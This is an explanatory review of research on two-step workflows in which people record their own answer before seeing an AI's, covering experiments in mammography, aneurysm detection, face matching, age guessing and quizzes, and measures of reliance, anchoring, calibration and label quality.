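# Two-step workflows that ask people to reason before they see an AI's answer: effects on accuracy, confidence and training labels

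## What a two-step workflow is and how its effects are measured

In a two-step workflow, a person studies a case and records an answer, then sees the AI's answer and either keeps the first answer or changes it. In a one-step workflow, the person sees the case and the AI's answer together and answers once. Designers of decision-support software add the extra step mainly because people often accept wrong AI answers, and someone who has already worked through a case may catch more of them. The extra step also provides an answer that the person gave before seeing the AI's answer to that case. Researchers need that answer to measure what the AI changed, and so do developers who use human answers as labels, the reference answers on which they train and test AI systems.

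### The procedure and its variants

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both workflows with veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Radiologists in the two-step group saw an X-ray of a dog beside a list of 33 possible findings. For their first answer, they set a slider between 0% and 100% for how likely each finding was to be present, marked it present or absent, and noted whether a colleague should give a second opinion. They then clicked a button to see the averaged output of eight neural networks, which gave a percentage for every finding and a red triangle beside each one that reached 60%. For example, if a radiologist had marked a finding absent and the model gave it 75%, the triangle showed that they disagreed. The radiologists could look at the image again and change their marks until the next image loaded, when their answers became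 final. The one-step group worked through the same images but saw the percentages and triangles from the start.

A full record of one case therefore holds the first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the time the person took. Small interface choices affect what the record means. In the Mars study, every slider started at 0% and every mark at "no", so the record looked the same whether a radiologist had considered a finding and ruled it out or had never looked for it. Requiring an explicit yes or no would remove the ambiguity but add 33 decisions per image.

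The first answer can be very brief. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had participants choose from two menus which ingredient to remove from a pictured meal and what to replace it with. Participants then saw a simulated AI's suggestion. Other researchers add a confidence rating. In their experiments for *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had participants rate their confidence on a seven-point scale with both the first and the final answer.

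The most demanding version of the workflow requires people to write down their reasons. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that an accountant record a conclusion, the evidence for it, a rationale and a confidence between 0% and 100% while the language model's panel stays hidden. Nobody has yet tried this protocol on accountants, and the paper leaves open whether answering first would reduce harmful reliance on the model or just make accountants more likely to stick to an early mistake.

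Reasons that people write after seeing the AI's answer differ from reasons they write beforehand. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 65 students had to accept or reject each AI suggestion about their writing and justify every decision. Their justifications record what they thought of the suggestions but cannot show how they would have handled the sentence on their own.

Asking for a first answer is one kind of cognitive forcing, which uses interface rules to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested it alongside two other kinds. One delayed the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds while showing a message that the AI was processing the image. The other hid the suggestion until the participant clicked to see it. Both give people a chance to think first but don't check whether they do. They also don't record a first answer, so researchers can compare groups of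 people but not one person's judgement of the same case before and after the advice.

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) raise the more basic concern that someone who answers first still has to make sense of the AI's output afterwards, and does so from the standpoint of their own prediction. They point to an alternative in which the AI presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without making a recommendation.

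### Where the idea came from

Psychologists used the sequence long before anyone put an AI in the adviser's place. In the judge-advisor system, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, one person makes an initial judgement, receives advice and then makes a final judgement. With numerical estimates the adviser's influence becomes a simple ratio, which Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, give as:

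advice taking = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way to the advice. This ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because there is no distance to move. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared guessing first and revising after the advice, which they call independent-then-revise, with seeing the advice first. Their comparison is the direct forerunner of the one between two-step and one-step workflows.

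Radiologists follow the same order when they use a program as a "second reader". They interpret the scan unaided, then turn on the program's output and look again. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules on radiological devices, the Food and Drug Administration in July 2017 authorised QuantX, the first program of its class meant for use as a second reader of breast MRI. The class covers software that helps to characterise a lesion, not software that only detects one.

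The word "forcing" comes from medicine. Diagnostic errors often stem from bias or from combining the evidence badly, even when the doctor has the necessary knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues recount that medical educators responded with courses on common pitfalls and with interventions at the moment of decision, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to rule out an alternative explicitly. Forensic science has a similar but stricter procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint or DNA examiner documents the features of the trace from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample, so that the sample cannot influence what the examiner finds in the trace.

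### A running example

This example uses a yes/no task in which a person working alone is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. These figures are close to those in experiments. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study were right 64% of the time before advice from AIs that were right 70% of the time, and the workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) had an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, 100 cases divide as follows.

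| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Independent errors are a convenient assumption. Hard cases are often hard for both, and shared errors shrink the 14 and the 24 alike.

The person and the AI disagree in 38 cases, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. Uptake is the share of those 38 in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it, under the name of reliance level, as a conditional probability:

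γ = Pr[a = y(AI) | y(AI) ≠ y(H)]

Here a is the person's final answer, y(AI) is the AI's answer, and y(H) is the person's answer before seeing the AI's. Like the advice-taking ratio, this measure is undefined when y(AI) and y(H) are equal.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. It can lower accuracy in the 14 cases in the upper right of the table, where the person gives up a right answer. In the 6 cases where both the person and the AI are wrong, the AI's answer only confirms an existing error. A researcher can tell these two situations apart only if the person gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. Under-reliance means rejecting an AI answer that is right when one's own is wrong, which can happen in 24 cases. A person who ignores the AI scores 70, one who always follows it scores 80, and one who picked the right side of every disagreement would score 94.

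### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues object to counting over-reliance case by case. If people cannot tell from a case which answer is right, their best policy in the running example is to follow the AI in all 38 disagreements, since it is right in 24 of them. Someone who does this accepts 14 wrong answers without choosing badly. Guo and colleagues therefore compare a person's uptake with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and call it over-reliance only when the person's uptake is higher. Most experiments still use the case-by-case count, which is easier to compute and records errors that actually happened, but it can include errors that result from reasonable decisions.

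The objection leads to a useful distinction between how often people follow the AI and whether they follow it in the right cases. The second is discrimination: how well a choice to accept advice, or a confidence rating, separates right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory has a standard measure of it, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies to people judging whether a theme is present in a text:

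d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

In the formula d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. When a person and the AI disagree, accepting a right AI answer is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. A person who decides by coin toss has a d′ of zero, while accepting 16 of 24 right answers and 6 of 14 wrong ones gives a d′ of about 0.6. The criterion, c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], measures a person's general tendency to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

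Guo and colleagues express the same distinction as lost accuracy. If the cases held enough information to settle every disagreement, 94 right answers would be possible. The person just described accepted the AI's answer 22 times and got 56 + 16 + 8 = 80 right. Accepting it 22 times, but only when it was right, would have given 92. Of the 14 right answers lost, 2 were lost through the wrong amount of reliance and 12 through relying on the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they re-analysed a 2021 experiment on law-school admission questions, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their accuracy much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

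### Anchoring, confidence and the Brier score

Anchoring is the pull that a previously seen value or answer, even an irrelevant one, has on a person's judgment. Chapman and Johnson (1999) describe a demonstration in which college-educated respondents added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Respondents with higher numbers tended to guess later years. The AI's answer can act as an anchor in a one-step workflow, and so can the person's own first answer in a two-step workflow.

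Confidence needs separate measures, because advice can alter it without altering the answer. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right: among all the answers a well-calibrated person gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. For N answers it is

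Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

The person in the running example, who states 70% confidence on every case, has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 90% every time with the same answers gives 0.25, the same as stating 50% every time. Suppose the person instead states 90% on half the cases and is right on 90% of those, then states 50% on the rest and is right on half of those. Accuracy is still 70% and calibration is still perfect, but the score improves to 0.17 because the person is now more confident on the cases they are more likely to get right, which is called discrimination. The Brier score therefore combines calibration and discrimination, and a change in the score alone is not enough to tell which of them changed.

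The score also requires people to report their confidence as probabilities. A seven-point rating can show that confidence rose after the advice and whether it was higher for right answers, but researchers can't check a "5" against how often the answers were right.

### Why final accuracy is not enough

People with the same final accuracy can produce answers that are not equally useful as labels. In the running example, someone who copies the AI throughout and the person with 22 acceptances out of 38 both finish with 80 right answers. The copier repeats all 20 of the AI's errors, so a developer who tested the AI against the copier's answers would find no errors. The other person shares 12 of those errors and adds 8 new ones. Final accuracy also doesn't show whether someone changed their answers. A person who finishes at 70% may have changed none, or may have changed 14, correcting seven wrong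 answers and making seven right answers wrong.

The share of final answers that match the AI's is a limited measure of its influence, because it includes cases where the person already agreed with the AI, 62 of them in the running example. *Barriers to AI Adoption* asked for an initial choice before showing the recommendation, because a single answer that matches the advice can't show whether the advice produced it. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants one AI adviser, final answers matched the AI's in 86% of cases when participants predicted incomes and in 80% when they predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Most of these matches were agreement that existed before the AI's answer appeared. The two tasks differed more among participants who had initially disagreed, who switched to the AI's answer 54% of the time in the first task and 33% in the second.

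A first answer is an imperfect record of unaided judgement. People who know that an AI's answer is coming may put less work into their own, and after seeing fifty of the AI's answers they may have picked up some of its habits. Researchers can check for both effects with a control group that never sees the AI, such as the one Buçinca and colleagues included. If first answers differ markedly from that group's, the workflow has already influenced them.

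## How the order of human and AI answers changes a judgement

The order of the human and AI answers affects a person's final judgement, although it would make no difference to someone who weighed the evidence perfectly. Seeing the AI's answer first can pull a person's judgement towards it, while people who have already answered can be reluctant to change their minds when the AI disagrees. A two-step workflow replaces the first effect with the second, which makes judgements worse on some tasks.

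### When the AI's answer comes first

People often estimate by starting from an available number and adjusting it, usually by too little. When the number is irrelevant, like the phone digits in the question about Attila the Hun, its influence is clearly an error. An AI's answer usually contains information about the case, so it is harder to say how much influence is too much.

An early answer also affects where people look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists who read mammograms with AI support detected cancers more accurately. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient as long as the AI has not missed anything.

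In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI program, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program. Their rate of eye fixations changed much less, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, so the readers may also have dismissed things they saw and would otherwise have reported.

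The same experiment included 14 cases that the program had wrongly marked as suspicious. The share of these that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, whereas a simple pull towards the AI would have lowered it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, includes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something as suspicious unaided, but only two did with the program. The program had placed three marks on it with low suspicion scores (35%, 35% and 10%), which readers may have taken as reassurance.

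*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how far experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The researchers simulated the AI, so they decided what it would suggest. Its suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorised correctly. The group sizes come from the publisher's summary, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

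| Experience | Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got most of the mammograms wrong. These percentages compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't measure how well the radiologists would have read the 12 mammograms in question without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments of this kind as a source of hypotheses that still need confirming.

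In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. When they had the program, they looked at its marks before the original images. In ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

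The effect of these false marks depended heavily on the readers' experience. The three inexperienced readers rated an aneurysm as "certainly not present" at the marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the program but only 7 with it, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three moderately experienced readers gave that rating 18 times without the program and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the three very experienced readers stayed at 19. The program also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

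Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the program. Some of that saving is intended, but readers said that having the AI's results encourages complacency and that radiologists need to make a deliberate effort to check every artery anyway. Two readers also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A person's final answer can therefore move towards the AI's even when their belief hasn't changed.

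### Anchoring or sensible trust?

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling this kind of influence a bias. He criticises two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched this figure. In the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the 36 test cases, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds per case followed the reversed predictions less often than workers who had 10, and the researchers concluded that extra time reduces anchoring. Collins replies that the workers had every reason to trust the AI, because the researchers had misled them about it.

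A short calculation supports him. Suppose that a worker alone is right 60% of the time and that the worker's errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI really were 85% accurate, it would be right in 79% of their disagreements:

(0.40 × 0.85) / (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15) = 0.34 / 0.43 ≈ 0.79

At 58% accuracy the figure drops to 48%. Always following the AI seemed an excellent policy from what the workers had heard, but it was actually about as good as tossing a coin.

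Collins also points out that in the second experiment, whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. In signal detection terms, the workers' criterion shifted without an improvement in discrimination. He adds that in most experiments the AI is better than the person, and people usually err by adjusting too far from its answer.

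Because of this objection, researchers need more evidence for anchoring than the fact that people followed wrong advice. The clearest evidence comes from advice that people know is worthless, since a sensible person would ignore it. When psychologists tested this with numerical estimates, participants still shifted towards advice they had been told was useless, and the shift remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice. Anchoring on advice therefore occurs, but these experiments don't establish how much of an AI's influence comes from it.

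If the AI is informative, researchers can vary its accuracy and tell people about the change. People's trust should fall when accuracy falls. Researchers can also compare each switch to the AI's answer with the confidence the person stated beforehand. Someone who is 95% sure, and whose confidence is well calibrated, should not switch to the answer of an AI that is 85% accurate, because their own answer will be right in 77% of such disagreements. This comparison requires a judgement made without the AI, either a first answer or a separate unaided reading like the one in the aneurysm study.

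The aneurysm results are hard to interpret because either anchoring or sensible trust in the AI could have produced them. Most of the ratings that rose with the AI had been "certainly not present" without it, which looks like anchoring. But the inexperienced readers had missed 31% of the aneurysms on their own, so their certainty was a poor guide and deferring to the program was reasonable overall, even though its false marks misled them. The very experienced readers had found 94% of the aneurysms unaided, so they had less reason to defer, and they hardly changed their ratings.

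The mammography results are more troubling because very experienced radiologists also deferred to the AI. However, the AI had been right on all of the first 10 cases. Someone who initially considered every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely should have estimated its accuracy at about 92% after those cases. The radiologists may have deferred too readily, or they may have reasonably trusted the AI because of its record. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

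### When the person answers first

In a two-step workflow, the person's first answer becomes the starting point. Researchers measure how far people move from it toward the advice with a ratio from judge-advisor experiments, usually called the weight of advice. If someone first answers 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 45, the weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25.

People usually give their own answer more than half the weight when they combine it with advice. In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) calculated these weights from respondents' initial opinions, the advice and their final judgements, and found that respondents tended to favour their own opinions. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this egocentric discounting.

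The cost of discounting depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose that neither the person nor the adviser is systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let σₚ² be the variance of the person's errors, that is, their average squared size, let σₐ² be the variance of the adviser's, and let w be the weight of advice. The final answer then has an error variance of

w²σₐ² + (1 − w)²σₚ²

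which is smallest when w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₐ²). For an adviser exactly as accurate as the person, the best weight is 0.5, and it halves the error variance. A weight of 0.25 cuts the variance by 37.5%, which is three-quarters of the possible gain. If the adviser's error variance is half the person's, the best weight rises to two-thirds and reduces the variance by 67%, while a weight of 0.25 reduces it by only 41%. The same habit of discounting therefore wastes more when the adviser is better.

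Discounting advice hurts accuracy more when the answer is yes or no, because the person cannot move part of the way toward the advice. Someone who becomes a little less sure but keeps the same answer gains no accuracy from the advice.

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people favour their own first answer over advice. People know the reasons behind their own answer but often not those behind the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Yaniv (2012) argues that having a prior opinion distorts the weight people give to others' opinions. Recording an answer may also commit a person to it, since changing it means admitting a mistake. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can affect how the person sees the case. A radiologist who has recorded "no fracture" may go back to the image and find support for that reading.

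These causes need different remedies. If people discount the AI because they can't see its reasons, showing those reasons should help. People might feel less committed to their first answer if it stayed private or the interface labelled it provisional. To reduce confirmation bias, the interface could ask people for the strongest evidence against their first answer before showing the AI's answer.

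Some researchers also defend discounting. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants in judge-advisor experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that trusting too easily can seriously harm them outside the laboratory, where discounting may therefore serve them well. This defence is weaker for a professional who uses one tested AI system every day, because the employer can measure and report that system's reliability.

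### Changing only the order

Neither the mammography nor the aneurysm experiment had a group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. Both show how seeing an AI's answer early can affect people's judgements, but not whether a two-step workflow would have prevented that effect. To test this, researchers have to give people the same advice at different times.

The issue dates back to the beginning of research on judge-advisor systems. Sniezek and Buckley's 1995 paper has both "cueing" and "cognitive conflict" in its title. The first term fits early advice well, since it can cue people to think of considerations that support it, and the second fits later advice, which can conflict with a view they already hold.

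Rader, Soll and Larrick tested the effect of order directly in five studies. *Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and earned a small bonus if they came within three years. Half received advice before they saw the photograph. The others guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise. Both groups believed that the advice came from another participant, but it was the median guess of a separate group, which made it more accurate than a typical individual's guess.

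The people who received the advice first trusted it less and "pushed away" from it, settling on an age somewhat above or below the advised one. Rader and colleagues found that this group was also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for further cues. People who guessed first felt confident in the advice and tended to follow it when it was close to their guess, but lost confidence in it and tended to ignore it when it was far from their guess.

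A further study with 1,232 people included bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who guessed before seeing the advice were more accurate than those who saw it first, whether the advice was good or bad. Those who saw it first stayed too close to bad advice and moved away from good advice unnecessarily. Either order was better than having no advice.

Of the classic experiments, this one gives the clearest support for answering first, but its findings apply only partly to AI. Participants believed the advice came from an ordinary person. If it came from a system far more accurate than its user, ignoring advice far from one's own estimate would lead to much larger errors. The advice-first group also received the advice before seeing the photograph, whereas a one-step workflow shows the case and the AI's answer together.

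Early advice also led these people to search more, while the readers in Taib's experiment missed cancers that the AI had not marked. The form of the advice may explain the difference. A suggested age prompts people to consider whether the face looks a little older or younger, but readers have no particular reason to look at an unmarked area of a mammogram.

### Revising after an AI's answer

Two experiments from 2026 recorded people's answers before and after they saw advice from a real AI system. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. A pop-up then showed an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their probability. The bonus was equally likely to depend on the first or the final probability,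 so participants had a reason to take both seriously. The AI, which used an age-estimation model published in 2018, was right 76.3% of the time.

Participants' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before they saw the AI's advice and 66.2% after. Copying the AI throughout would have raised this to 76.3%. Participants left 78.6% of their probabilities unchanged, including many where they already agreed with the AI, as they did in 62.5% of all cases. But even if they never changed a probability when they agreed with the AI, they left at least 43% unchanged when they disagreed. Kovach and colleagues note similar underweighting of AI advice among professional radiologists.

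Participants changed their estimates more when they had strongly disagreed with the AI than when they had been unsure. When they had put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI said "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had put it between 40% and 50%, the same answer raised it by only about 8 percentage points. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. If its errors were independent of the participants', Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, should have raised an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%, and one of 45% to about 69%.

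So people moved too little when they were unsure, which is when the advice could have helped most. When they were nearly certain, they moved more than the formula implies, though this may have been sensible if they were often wrong when nearly certain. Even then the average stayed below 50%. Recording only yes/no answers would have missed much of this movement.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about sensible trust. Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was, overall and for each age group, and told the others nothing. The information hardly changed what participants believed. Afterwards the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the uninformed group at 67%. Both groups revised in much the same way, but because their beliefs were so similar, this does not show that people ignore accuracy when they weigh advice. Within the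 sample, participants who thought the AI more accurate gave it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first probabilities gave it less. Both patterns are consistent with sensible trust.

Quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) made far better use of their AI advisers. In 24 matches, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. On the questions that called for collaboration, a team conferred and gave an unscored first answer. It then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer, which was scored.

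The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% if they had always chosen the better of the two AI answers. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%.

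The first answer held these teams back much less than it did the people guessing ages. In about half of the cases, the team had no first answer or was not confident in it, and in those cases the team adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Quiz players often know when they don't have the answer, and can recognise a right answer that they could not recall. Almost everyone forms some impression of age from a face, and the verdict "more likely over 21" includes nothing that helps a person check whether it is right.

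The teams did much worse when their first answer was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it. In those cases, they failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. (The published version of the paper revises the three error rates slightly, to 1.5%, 3.7% and 60.7%.) Gor and colleagues attribute these failures to confirmation bias, but the objection about sensible trust applies here too. Quiz questions have so many possible wrong answers that two parties who reason independently will seldom give the same one. Agreement is therefore usually a good sign that an answer is right, and a team that keeps its answer for that reason may be making a reasonable choice, even when the answer is wrong.

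A stated reason could outweigh an AI's agreement with the players. In one match, one AI gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the text of the question, and switched to its answer, which was right. Across the matches, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This comparison is observational, and such explanations may be more common for easier questions, but it fits the idea that people discount advice partly because they cannot see the reasons for it.

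## Accuracy in experiments with lay participants

Answering before seeing advice made people better at guessing ages when they believed the advice came from another person. The results are weaker with AI advice. Interfaces that make lay participants think first have reduced over-reliance on the AI, but in most experiments the final answers were about as accurate as when participants saw the AI's answer straight away.

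### Three ways to make people think first

Much of the later work builds on the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace for 75% of the meals. The researchers designed its mistakes so that it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second-largest source, which had few carbohydrates.

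The results come from 199 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. In the three forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked to see it, depending on the design. In two comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Another group worked without AI.

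| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, participants in the forcing designs chose its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately. They still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Across all meals, the forcing designs and the immediate designs did not differ significantly on any measure.

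These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. Participants must have found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals when they saw the suggestion immediately, and in about 67% in the forcing designs. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 on the other three-quarters, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

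All of these results pool the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues give no separate figures for answering first, and report only that the three designs did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that they work equally well, because the analysis of wrong AI answers covers only 663 decisions across five designs. About 130 of these, from roughly 44 people, came from the design in which participants answered first, so a true difference of ten percentage points between two forcing designs could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment supports making people think before they accept an AI's answer, but it doesn't establish that answering first works better than a 30-second wait, or how much answering first alone reduces over-reliance.

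### Who benefits and who objects

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task more difficult. They also trusted the AI slightly less and wanted to use the system often slightly less, though these two differences could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their main evidence is that participants who trusted and liked the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Someone who distrusts an AI will reject more of its wrong answers under any design, so this correlation may come partly from differences between people rather than between designs.

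Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half. In the low-scoring half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between the two groups.

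The gap is much smaller for the first part of the task, finding the right ingredient. Forcing raised the share who did this from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half. Both groups got better at noticing the AI's mistake, but the high scorers were more likely to then find the best replacement. Forcing did not significantly improve either group's accuracy over all meals.

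High scorers gained most from the forcing designs, but they also trusted the AI less in them (3.56 against 3.89) and liked the system less. Low scorers' ratings hardly changed. If users could switch the extra step off, the people it helps most might be the first to do so. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where a model predicts that it will improve the decision, and using stricter versions for people who are less inclined to think hard, since they seem to mind it less.

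### Experiments that tested answering first separately

Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen as earlier support for answering first. The experiment's tasks included predicting loan defaults, and people made marginally better decisions when they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, compared a group using a one-step workflow with a group using a two-step workflow to predict whether offenders would be arrested again. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses their data, the participants were 531 laypeople on Mechanical Turk, who assessed people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts. They learned the true outcome for the first 14 offenders and saw a model's predictions for the rest. The model used logistic regression, a standard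 statistical method for estimating probabilities.

The two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy, false positives or false negatives. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that participants who answered first relied on the model at a rate closer to the ideal. But they were no better, and possibly slightly worse, at telling when the model was more likely than they were to be right.

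The re-analysis also suggests why the order made so little difference to the yes/no predictions. Participants who could see the model's predictions were about as accurate in their yes/no answers as people working alone, so it could hardly matter when they saw them. Participants gained more from the model when they gave probabilities, which they could adjust by small amounts.

The results of Agudo and colleagues (2024) were more favourable to answering first. In two experiments, participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgement. An independent judgement is most useful when the AI is wrong, and in these experiments wrong support reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before judging.

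### Face matching with a highly accurate AI

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked participants to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, and used a real AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the experiment that tested answering first, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer visible from the start, and 40 in a version of the two-step workflow that showed the AI's answer only if it contradicted their first answer. Participants knew this, so when nothing appeared they could infer that the AI agreed.

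The published percentages for the two-step version correspond to the following numbers of decisions.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the AI | 2,844 | 66 |
| Disagreed, then switched | 200 | 31 |
| Disagreed, kept first answer | 138 | 161 |
| Total | 3,182 | 258 |

Participants' first answers were right 88.3% of the time and their final answers 93.2%. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched answers 44% of the time, and 200 of their 231 switches were to a right answer. In these disagreements they accepted 59% of the AI's right answers and 16% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2, twice that of the person in the running example. So they were fairly good at recognising when the AI was right, even though it gave no explanation.

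The same people answered correctly about 92.3% of the time when they could see the AI's answer from the start. The difference of 0.9 percentage points between the two workflows was not significant. With either workflow, people were significantly more accurate than without AI, and about as accurate as the AI alone.

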